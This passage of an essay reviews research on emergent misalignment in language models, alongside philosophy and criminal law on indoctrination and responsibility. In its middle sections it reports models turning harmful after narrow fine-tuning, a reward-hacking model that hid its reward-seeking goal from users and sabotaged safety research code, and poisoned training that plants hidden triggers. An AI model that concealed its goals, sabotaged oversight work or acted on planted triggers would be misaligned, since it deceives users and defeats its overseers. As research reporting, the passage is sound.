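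### Insecure code for a class

The team trained one comparison model on the same requests paired with secure code, and it showed no misalignment, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports. Fine-tuning on code was therefore not enough to cause the change. Another group of models had learned to stop refusing dangerous requests, but they gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code. A greater willingness to comply with dangerous requests therefore doesn't fully explain the harm.

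In the most revealing comparison, the users in the training data said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's replies in that data were nearly the same as before, but training on them produced little of the broad misalignment.

A pharmacology lecturer and a poisoner may teach the same list of lethal doses, but only the poisoner's student also learns that killing people is normal. The model seems to have picked up on a similar difference, since the assistant harmed someone who trusted it in the original examples but gave a student what they asked for in the class version.

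Developers now use this effect by rewording training requests so that a bad response looks acceptable. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work in which this rewording reduced emergent misalignment in one OpenAI model from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

The class comparison has not held up in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated it on a smaller open model with 14 billion parameters. The model gave harmful answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time after training on the plain insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% of the time after training on the class version. The first training step on the plain version did push the model slightly further toward harmful answers than the first step on the class version, but this difference did not show up in what the model eventually wrote. The comparison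 is good evidence about GPT-4o, but it may not apply to language models in general.

### Which character the model plays

The leading explanation is that the training changed which character the model plays. According to Marks and colleagues, training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would write it. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program is probably malicious, so training on such replies strengthens malicious traits in general. When the same code is for a class, the person supplying it is probably just helpful.

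It is less obvious why the model doesn't learn to be malicious only about code. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Qureshi (2026) that a character who is kind and honest about everything except Python would be very strange, and that pretraining text contains few people like that. A generally bad character is a more probable fit. Evans admits that this isn't a full explanation, but another of his team's experiments supports it. They trained a model on 90 harmless facts about tastes and biography, such as a favorite composer, that together fit Adolf Hitler but never named him or mentioned politics. The model then said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views.

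Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and searched for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after training on bad examples. The most influential pattern normally appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions give fewer.

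Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the earlier finding by Tice and colleagues that pretraining text about badly behaved AI can make a model choose harmful options more often.

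Nadaf tested the idea by blocking a small group of persona-related patterns throughout fine-tuning. Harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size had no effect. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior it was trained on, so the result provides little evidence about why that behavior generalizes.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the bad training examples in the original model's internal representation. After training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training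 examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average. In one model, bad medical advice and insecure code produced almost unrelated internal changes.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single villainous persona takes over the whole model, since such a persona should be about equally harmful on every subject. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that training strengthens some bad traits in some settings. Distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code would lead to praise for Nazis at all.

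### Learning to cheat, and goals that nobody intended

A developer has little reason to train a model on thousands of examples of sabotaged code. A more realistic problem is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores by cheating during reinforcement learning.

In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly. Evans told Qureshi that when a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. When the researchers set it to work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the project. This attempt is more worrying than the antifreeze muffins because it happened during practical work.

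Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects in models trained to cheat on real coding problems. The models scored zero on their main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine human oversight. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies cheating in a simple test environment, treats it as an open question whether reward hacking spreads beyond code.

A harmful goal that arises this way is accidental, because the developer wanted working programs but wrote a scoring rule that cheating could satisfy. Someone who secretly adds bad examples to a company's training data to make its model harm people is instilling the goal deliberately. The insecure-code experiment falls between the two, since the researchers deliberately trained the model to write insecure code but did not expect it to become harmful in other ways. A gang that trains a boy to pick pockets and finds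 that he has also become cruel is in a similar position.

In his defense of brainwashed offenders, Richard Delgado attributes the guilty intent to the captor who wanted the crime committed. This defense could apply to a model that someone deliberately poisoned, but it does not fit accidental reward hacking, because no human intended the sabotage.

Developers who cause misalignment by accident can still be careless. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples and found mild misalignment once a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. Developers who know about such results have a reason to check their training data and scoring rules, and can't easily claim that broad misalignment was unforeseeable.

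### How easily retraining reverses the change

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to remove nearly all the harmful answers on their main test. A similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well, although it had nothing to do with code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behavior remained above its original level even after more training.

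Later work makes the repair look less complete. The first experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also showed a few good examples erasing the misalignment almost at once, but this turned out to be largely due to a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed this difference, further training could make the models misaligned again, then aligned, over repeated cycles.

Evans's team found that retraining can hide misalignment without removing it. Their retrained models behaved almost entirely normally on ordinary tests, but the harmful behavior often returned when a prompt resembled the original training examples. Mixing good examples with bad ones caused a similar problem. For example, the team trained a model on normal recipes along with seafood recipes that contained poisonous ingredients. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested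 stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry.

Patty Hearst stopped calling herself a guerrilla within months of her arrest, which made people doubt that her conversion had gone very deep. A model's quick recovery after retraining is a reason for similar doubt about how deep its misalignment went, but the seafood experiment is a reason to doubt the recovery too.

Prevention may be more dependable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept, on average, 93% of the coding skill the training was meant to teach.

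### Values taught through documents

Developers can also try to give a model good values before fine-tuning begins. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on sample conversations with the same message. But the documents were much longer than the conversations, so the first model was trained on far more relevant text.

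The advantage did not last through ordinary fine-tuning on other subjects. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 examples, and practically equal after 5,000. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of their documents lasted through millions of fine-tuning examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. They gave their documents to a model that had already learned to act as an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started with one that had not.

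Other work suggests that timing matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared teaching an assistant's values from the start of pretraining with adding them only at the end. The model taught from the start followed its written principles more closely and made better choices in dilemmas, and its advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which teaching values before post-training made models more robustly aligned. The animal study shows that such values can still fade if developers do nothing to preserve them.

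### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the evidence about its successors is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. These were among the largest models in the study, and Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that larger models are more susceptible.

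*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. Deception increased especially consistently, and two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently. Studies may disagree about size partly because they use different training examples, since bad medical or financial advice usually has a stronger effect than insecure code.

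Li and colleagues also found the link between distance and harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026. Evans told Qureshi that stronger models do not appear to be immune, though he thinks nobody understands well how the effect changes as models improve. None of these experiments used the leading commercial models of autumn 2026. Narrow training can probably still have broad effects on those models, but the percentages from GPT-4o are a poor guide to how often this would happen.

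### Whether the model holds these values

The experiments show that training changed what the models wrote and, in Anthropic's case, what one model did when carrying out tasks. It's much less clear that any of them came to hold harmful values the way Ongwen or JoJo might have.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked fine-tuned versions of one open model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted them better. The version trained on risky financial advice nearly always chose the misaligned AI, and it identified its own most harmful answers as typical of itself 99% of the time. The version trained on insecure code always chose the aligned AI and identified its most harmful answers as typical of itself only 14% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked it each test question ten times, it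 gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions.

The financial version resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who endorses the desire he acts on, but its self-description is little evidence of endorsement if the model is playing a villain, since it would also answer questions about itself in character. The insecure-code version's denial likewise doesn't show that it resembles the unwilling addict, who struggles against his own conduct. Preliminary evidence from the models' internals suggests that they represent harmful behavior and self-description separately, so one can change without the other.

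The "toxic persona" pattern doesn't show whether the model approves of harm either. The pattern helps cause the harmful answers, but a novelist's understanding of a murderer also helps cause the murderer's lines, even if the novelist disapproves of murder.

The original GPT-4o experiment is weak evidence that the model had a harmful goal, even if having one only means reliably favoring actions that lead to a certain harmful result. On the fairer set of questions, about 6% of the model's answers were clearly harmful, and those answers had no common aim. Anthropic's cheating model is a stronger candidate for having such a goal, because it wrote down a goal in its private reasoning, concealed it from the user and sabotaged real work.

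## Implanted values and agents with no prior self

GPT-4o almost never gave harmful answers before researchers trained it on insecure code. Patricia Hearst was likewise an ordinary student before her kidnapping, and her defense relied on the contrast between that student and the bank robber. Other agents have no better past. For example, a language model may pick up a harmful tendency during pretraining, before it has any settled character. Two families of thought experiments separate these situations, one in which somebody overwrites an existing person's values and one in which somebody designs an agent from the start.

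### Waking up with someone else's values

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann does philosophy twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that many other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he has psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, then has brainwashers secretly instill them in Beth and erase any competing values. Beth now loves her long days at work and, like Ann, would approve of her values if she examined them. Mele thinks Ann governs her own life and Beth does not, although nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them.

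*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) introduces the subject with a later version by Mele that ends in a killing. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he was cruel to animals but had reservations about it, and he deliberately got rid of those reservations. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and replaces them with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbor George. The desire surprises her, because she still has her memories, but it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon. Many readers blame Chuck for his murders but don't blame Sally for killing George.

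These stories leave out much of what makes real indoctrination hard to judge. Nobody threatened Beth or Sally, so neither could plead duress. They did not suffer, so pity can't explain why readers excuse them. A prosecutor could not argue that they should have resisted, because neither knew what was happening.

In another variation, an electromagnetic storm changes Natalie, a kind woman, in the same way while she sleeps. Anyone who would excuse Sally but not Natalie has to explain why it matters that a person did the damage. Delgado's theory gives Natalie no defense because it attributes the guilty intent to the captor, and she has no captor.

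Suppose instead that the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values and he starts doing charitable deeds. Many people would deny him credit for these deeds, which suggests they think overwriting someone's values affects praise as well as blame. Some philosophers do give him credit, arguing that he now does the right thing for the right reasons.

### Diana and Ernie

Mele's other story is part of an old dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people could be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this.

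Diana, a goddess, lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe. She uses this knowledge to create a zygote, or fertilized egg, in a woman named Mary. Diana knows that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who thirty years later will perform the act that brings the event about. Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

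1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

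Mele offers the argument as a challenge for compatibilists to answer and doesn't commit himself to its conclusion.

Diana finishes her work before Ernie exists, so she erases none of his values and overrides none of his judgments. A natural explanation of why Sally has an excuse is that the psychologists bypassed her capacity to control her own mind. De Marco and Cyr point out that this explanation does not apply to Ernie. His capacities, once he has them, work exactly as other people's do.

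The argument's first premise is also less obvious than the claim that Sally is not to blame. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases do not support that premise.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, uses four cases to argue in small steps from manipulation to ordinary life. In each case, Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill a woman named White, and he meets the usual compatibilist conditions for moral responsibility. He approves of the desire he acts on, and his thinking responds to reasons.

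1. Neuroscientists who can control Plum's brain remotely press a button just before he begins to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White. He would not have done so without their intervention.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically, knowing that he will later decide to kill White.
3. Plum's community indoctrinates him from early childhood, with the same result.
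4. Plum grows up normally in a deterministic universe and ends up reasoning in the same way.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case and that no case differs from the next in any way that affects his responsibility. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the last case either. He argues that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

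The step from the button case to the programming case is weaker than it looks. By pressing the button, the neuroscientists interfere with a man who would otherwise have spared White, whereas by programming him at birth they produce the only Plum there has ever been. If Plum is excused in the button case because the earlier Plum was displaced, that excuse doesn't extend to the other three cases.

Pereboom himself thinks nobody deserves blame in the sense that would justify making them suffer for what they did. He would still let a state detain dangerous people, much as it may quarantine someone with an infectious disease. On his view, Dominic Ongwen has an excuse, but so does a commander who ordered identical attacks after a happy childhood. The view therefore can't support the idea behind Ongwen's reduced sentence, that his history made him a special case.

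### Blaming the manipulated agent anyway

Harry Frankfurt would blame Plum in all four cases. He holds that someone who is given a new character by a manipulator is morally responsible for the conduct it leads to. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes this as biting the bullet. Frankfurt has to say that Sally is as much to blame for killing George as Chuck is for the murder he commits.

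Michael McKenna tries to make this easier to accept by reversing Pereboom's argument. He starts with the Plum who had a normal upbringing and says that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should be equally undecided about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control. McKenna also points to real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, such as some new parents and religious converts. We usually still hold them responsible. But unlike Sally, most of them could think about the change while it was happening.

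McKenna's reversal at best leaves the dispute between compatibilists and their critics unresolved. His better suggestion is that people whose values were overwritten are fully responsible for what they do but responsible for fewer things. Chuck is responsible for killing a man and for making himself into someone who enjoys it, while Sally is responsible only for the killing. This explains some of the difference people see between them, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks Sally is not to blame for the killing at all.

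Others hold that manipulation reduces blame without removing it. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum in Pereboom's first case is less blameworthy because doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people. They measure that difficulty by how rarely he would refrain from killing for gain if circumstances were slightly different.

Patrick Todd argued that incompatibilists don't need to show that Ernie is blameless. He reasoned that if Diana's design makes Ernie even a little less to blame, and Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, then determinism makes everyone less to blame. Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept that conclusion. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that they can, because compatibilists claim only that people can be responsible if determinism is true, not that determinism has no effect on how much they are to blame.

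### Requiring the right history

The historical view seems to excuse Beth and Sally without excusing everyone. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible only if they act from a way of deciding that they have made their own, which people normally do while growing up. A child learns that her choices affect the world and that others can fairly hold her to account for them. She has to learn this from experience, not through trickery or brainwashing. Ann went through this process with the outlook she still acts on, whereas Beth went through it with an outlook she no longer has.

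Ernie meets this condition because he grew up normally. Fischer accepts the consequence, and argues in *Zygote Argument Remixed* that the intentions of Ernie's makers are irrelevant to his responsibility as an adult, even if an ordinary couple conceived him with a specific plan for what he would do thirty years later.

Fischer and Ravizza's account would face more difficulty if neuroscientists also programmed Plum to go through the process of taking responsibility for how he makes decisions. Fischer grants that Plum is morally responsible in Pereboom's first three cases but denies that he is blameworthy, because of the manipulation. This preserves the verdict most people want, that Plum is not to blame, but the history their account requires then explains less of that verdict.

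Mele's own condition is that a person does not authentically have a particular value if something compelled them to have it and they did not arrange the compulsion themselves. Part of what he means by compulsion is that the person's psychology prevents them from deliberately bringing about conditions in which they could drop or weaken the value. A man who asks a hypnotist to make him hate cigarettes still has an authentic dislike of smoking, because he arranged the compulsion himself.

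This condition can apply to agents who never had other values. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with built-in values that it can't shed. The agent has no self-control to bypass at that point, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. He says the same about values engineered into a very young agent who can't yet control its own mental life.

Ishtiyaque Haji's theory also covers children. He thinks people must act from values that are genuinely theirs, and that an upbringing gives a child such values only if it helps her learn to evaluate her values and leaves her free not to act on them. His example is a child whose parents beat her into being sweet. He holds that her sweetness isn't authentic, even if she had no earlier character for them to destroy, because the beatings stunted her ability to develop.

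### What the brainwashing excuse needs

Sally's earlier values ruled out killing George, and she would have spared him if nobody had erased them. Her friends can truthfully say that the killing was not like her. This is the core of the brainwashing excuse, and it requires a prior self. Hearst's prosecutors understood this when they called an expert to say that she had belonged to the SLA in spirit all along. Michael Moore's suggestion that she lacked a fair chance to test her new beliefs against her other beliefs also depends on her having held beliefs before.

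Ernie acted in character. If Diana had made a different zygote, Mary would have had a different child, not a better-behaved Ernie. So he can't complain that Diana took a better character away from him, though he can object to her plans for him.

A designed agent can still be less than fully responsible. Ernie has a poor excuse mainly because he has had thirty ordinary years to meet other people, hear objections and change his mind. Suppose instead that Mele's devil creates an adult with Chuck's values one morning, and this man kills a stranger that afternoon. If he can't recognize any reason to spare the stranger, he lacks normative competence, and Wolf would exempt him as she does JoJo. If he can recognize such reasons but has had only a few hours to examine values he cannot shed, he is not exempt, but he still has some excuse because he never had a fair chance to become a different person.

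A designed agent may therefore be responsible, exempt or excused, depending on what it can understand and how much chance it has had to revise the values its maker gave it. Its lack of a prior self rules out only the excuse that someone else's values replaced its own.

Ongwen falls between Sally and the devil's creation. He was calm and well behaved before the LRA abducted him at about nine, so he had a prior self of a kind, but a nine-year-old has hardly begun to choose his values. His lawyer's claim that he had no mind of his own also fits an agent with no prior self better than it fits a convert. Ongwen's best argument was that he formed his adult values in a place where questioning them was dangerous, not that the LRA replaced a finished character. Haji's account explains why that could count in his favor.

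### Is designing a machine like manipulating a person?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's theory to machines. Many arguments against holding robots responsible rest on something robots lack, such as emotions, and engineers can reply that they will add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a robot that is already conscious, has emotions and can criticize its own values. They argue that it still would not be responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities in a way that resembles what the brainwashers did to Beth.

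Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed he has a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They think a robot can't do the same, because it needs a built-in objective before it will do anything. It may learn a great deal that its designers did not foresee, but the objective guides the learning and the robot can't get rid of it. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), adds that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible for what they do together with humans either. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also denies that AI systems can be responsible, because they depend on human goals that their designers build in.

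In 2023 another philosopher reached a similar conclusion by comparing machines with companies. People design both to serve human goals, and the philosopher argues that this design works like covert manipulation. A company can still be responsible because its directors are people who can question its purpose and rewrite its rules. A machine has no such members, and if it revises its own program, it does so by standards that came from the original design. But the philosopher concedes that if designers give a machine only a vague goal, such as making people happy, and let it work out the rest, their influence might be weak enough for the machine to be responsible.

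One objection is that people don't choose their starting points either. Evolution gives babies hunger and a need for affection. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is the kind that removes autonomy. But they also say, following Mele, that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. If so, evolution can compel values too, and the objection still applies. They could reply that humans can shed more of what they start with. That is probably true when the comparison is with their imaginary robot, but then the problem is the robot's inability to change, and its origin in a factory would not matter if it could change as the mercenary did.

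Their picture of a built-in objective also fits language models badly. Training a model with a scoring rule does not necessarily give it the goal of scoring highly. Unlike Diana, who foresaw exactly what Ernie would do, the researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code did not expect it to praise Nazis. The broad misalignment was closer to what the storm did to Natalie, although the researchers chose the training that caused it.

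In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) rejects Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion. He reviews philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. The theories differ in how much they restrict the designer. On a view like Frankfurt's, it should be enough to build an agent that endorses the desires it acts on. On Fischer and Ravizza's, the agent would also have to come to see itself as accountable, without being deceived into it.

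Gudmunsen had been more pessimistic two years earlier. In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), he argued that designed systems generally can't be responsible because they are not autonomous, though some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. He thought the most promising route was to let artificial agents evolve. His later claim is more convincing as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't show that any existing model meets the conditions for responsibility.

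### Looking for a model's prior self

The brainwashing excuse applies to a trained model only if something with other values existed before the harmful training. One candidate is the base model. *Why the concept of AI alignment as it is currently formulated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers wrong an AI when they let it become intelligent and then alter it to fit their own morality. According to the essay, pretraining harms nobody because the mind and its picture of the world develop together, but later training on human feedback does harm because it forces changes on a mind that has already formed. A commenter replied that developers create the AI in a certain state and that nothing existed beforehand that could have consented.

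The essay is right that the order matters, since the brainwashing excuse applies only if a mind existed before the brainwashing. But the base model is a poor candidate for that earlier mind. It can continue a text in the voice of a saint or a murderer, depending on the text it receives. If asked whether it minds further training, it might produce a character who objects on one attempt and a character who is delighted on another. Marks and colleagues compare the base model to an author, and it looks more like that than like a person with values. A human author also has her own convictions outside her books, but it is unclear whether a base model has anything comparable.

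Even if the base model were a prior self, training it to be kind would displace that self just as training it to be cruel would. An assistant's good conduct would then be no more its own than Chuck's charity was after the psychologists implanted it. Anyone who uses this argument to excuse harmful models also has to stop giving well-behaved ones credit.

The assistant that exists before harmful fine-tuning is a much better candidate for a prior self. The original GPT-4o behaved in fairly stable ways, and further training on a narrow set of examples changed that behavior. It had no say in the change, which is close to what happened to Sally. Researchers could restore most of the old behavior with brief retraining, and they still had the unaltered original for comparison.

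The psychologists who changed Sally left no kind Sally behind, but the researchers changed a copy of GPT-4o, and the original went on answering questions as before. One could say that the copy used to be the good assistant and lost its values, or that the training produced a new character that never had any other values. On the second description, the good assistant did nothing wrong. The brainwashing excuse works only on the first, because it requires a single agent who had one set of values and then acted on another. Philosophers have also questioned whether Sally survives the change, but she at least has a continuous body and her memories, and it is much less clear what would make two versions of a model the same agent.

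Some models had no assistant character before they acquired a harmful tendency. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, pretraining text gave models a tendency to choose harmful options before anyone had trained them to be assistants. A model might also learn to cheat during the same reinforcement learning that teaches it to be useful. In these cases the harmful tendency is part of the model's first settled character, so the model is in Ernie's position, except that nobody planned the result as Diana did.

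Such a model would need a different excuse, and there is one in Mele's condition if the model can properly be blamed at all. Developers normally keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it. The model can reconsider something within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. Ernie had thirty years in which an experience could change him permanently. A model that can't retrain itself depends on its developers for any lasting change, which makes it more like the devil's creation.

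### When training also produces the endorsement

On Frankfurt's view, how a model acquired its values would not matter if it wholeheartedly endorsed them. Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company says that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and it hopes that Claude's choices can still be its own if they are a coherent and rational expression of who Claude is and Claude endorses them.

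But training can produce the endorsement along with the values. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Claude's reply when the author asked about a "soul doc" describing how Anthropic had trained it to be. Claude wrote that its values seemed to match the document, but that it could not tell whether training had been designed to make it endorse them. It added that even its ability to ask the question might be trained.

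The author replied that an agent can be fully autonomous if its values are coherent, it endorses them on reflection, and they guide its behavior as it would wish. The author added that nothing can control its own origin and that people are just less aware of what shaped them. The author also doubted that deliberate design threatens autonomy any more than natural selection does. Claude answered that this helped.

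This is a reasonable reply to the worry about origins, since nobody would have any values if agents had to create their own. But it does not deal with Beth. Her new values are coherent, they guide her work and she endorses them on reflection, so she passes the author's test as easily as Ann does. Anyone who thinks the dean wronged Beth by taking over her life needs to add a condition about her history.

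The exchange also leaves open whether Claude endorses its values at all. Chatbots often agree with the person they are talking to, so Claude's answer is weak evidence that the argument persuaded it. The author hoped that future models trained on the conversation would take comfort from it. If they do express comfort, the training will be one obvious explanation. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and says it therefore doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the company got things right.

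Human endorsement has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Hearst said in a recording that nobody had brainwashed her, but a successful brainwasher would have wanted her to say exactly that. Her later conduct was better evidence, because she kept to her new beliefs for months when she could have walked away. Researchers would want to know whether a model keeps to its professed values when a user argues skillfully against them or when nothing in the prompt hints at the expected answer, and whether it ever criticizes the document that describes those values. Passing such tests would show only that the model's endorsement is stable, as Beth's would also be.

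## Whether blaming the indoctrinator clears the indoctrinated

The dean who has Beth brainwashed does her a serious wrong, and so did Joseph Kony to the children his fighters abducted. But blaming the indoctrinator, the person or body that imposed the values, does not necessarily clear the indoctrinated of blame for what they go on to do. Criminal law can convict a leader of his followers' crimes and convict the followers too. It convicts only the person in the background when the one who acts is merely a tool.

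### Tools and followers

Victor McAlevy sold farm equipment he did not own to an unsuspecting buyer, who took it away. A Virginia court convicted McAlevy of stealing it. In *McAlevy v. Com* (2005), the Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the conviction because a person who commits a crime through an "innocent or unwitting agent" counts as a main offender. Lawyers call this innocent agency, and it also covers an adult who sends a small child to steal.

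The buyer is innocent because he didn't know the facts, and the child because he is too young, not because the person behind them is guilty. So anyone who wants to treat Patty Hearst as an innocent agent first has to show that she was not to blame, which is the point in dispute.

Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, by contrast, covers someone who commits a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". ICC judges interpret it using a theory that the German lawyer Claus Roxin published in 1963, after the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized mass murder from an office. Roxin thought a leader can control a crime through a hierarchical organization whose members are interchangeable, because if one man refuses the order, another will carry it out. Under his theory, that control makes the leader guilty of murder, and the man who obeys is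 also guilty because he chose to kill.

In a 2008 decision about Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, ICC judges added that a leader may also secure automatic obedience through violent training. Their example was abducting children and teaching them to shoot, pillage, rape and kill. This fits the LRA closely but is hard to reconcile with Roxin's theory, in which the follower is guilty because he could have refused and let someone else commit the crime. A follower whose training made refusal unthinkable is closer to a tool. Article 25 allows the court to convict the leader in either case, so it doesn't settle how much the follower is to blame.

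### What Lubanga and Kony answer for

The ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga in its first verdict, in March 2012. He had led a militia in the Ituri region of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The judges found that he and others had jointly conscripted and enlisted children under 15 and used them to fight in 2002 and 2003. They held that a child's agreement to join was no defense. Lubanga was sentenced to 14 years in prison and completed the sentence in 2020.

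Lubanga's conviction was for using the children and did not cover what they did. The court treated the children as his victims, but it had ruled in 2009 that the people they attacked were not victims of his crime. His conviction therefore leaves open whether a 14-year-old in his militia who burned down a house was to blame for it.

Kony faces charges both for recruiting children and for what his fighters did. TRT World's *ICC confirms 39 war crimes charges against Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony* reports that judges confirmed every charge against him. In 29 of them he is accused as an "indirect co-perpetrator", meaning that he allegedly committed the crimes with other leaders and through the LRA's fighters. These charges include murder and torture in attacks on a school and on camps for displaced people, and conscripting children under 15. The other ten concern two victims whom he allegedly forced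 to be his wives.

The judges confirmed the charges against Kony in November 2025, after the court's first confirmation hearing without the suspect. According to Observador's *Tribunal Penal Internacional inicia audiência à revelia contra líder ugandês* (2025), lawyers for 5,795 victims asked the judges to confirm the charges, while Kony's defense called the hearing an enormous waste of time and money. The court cannot try him unless he is present. He has been a fugitive for two decades, and it is uncertain whether he is alive.

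If Kony ever stands trial, a conviction would not clear Dominic Ongwen, whom the court has already convicted for some of the same attacks and for conscripting children himself. It also would not hold anyone to account for making Ongwen what he was, because the charges against Kony, like those against Ongwen, do not go back as far as Ongwen's abduction.

### John Muhammad and Lee Malvo

In October 2002, John Allen Muhammad, a 41-year-old Gulf War veteran, and Lee Boyd Malvo, a 17-year-old he had indoctrinated, killed ten people in sniper shootings around Washington, D.C. American courts then had to judge both the indoctrinator and the boy.

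*Lee Boyd Malvo v. State of Maryland* (McDonald, 2022), a ruling by Maryland's highest court, summarizes a psychiatrist's account of Malvo's earlier life. His parents separated when he was five. From age nine, he spent long periods with other people while his mother looked for work, and he suffered physical and emotional abuse. He met Muhammad in Antigua at 15, adopted his religion and accent, and began calling himself John Lee Muhammad. In December 2001 his mother traveled to Washington State to get him back, but the next month he rejoined Muhammad, who isolated him, trained him for combat and constantly exposed him to anti-government ideas.

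Malvo's lawyers called more than 40 witnesses to support his insanity defense in Virginia in 2003. A psychiatrist who had interviewed him 20 times reported that Muhammad's coercive persuasion had caused a dissociative disorder. He thought Malvo was "severely impaired" in his ability to tell right from wrong and to resist the impulse to commit the crimes. Severe impairment is less than complete inability, and the jury convicted him. The prosecutors asked for death, but the jury chose life without parole. Another jury chose death for Muhammad, and Virginia executed him in 2009.

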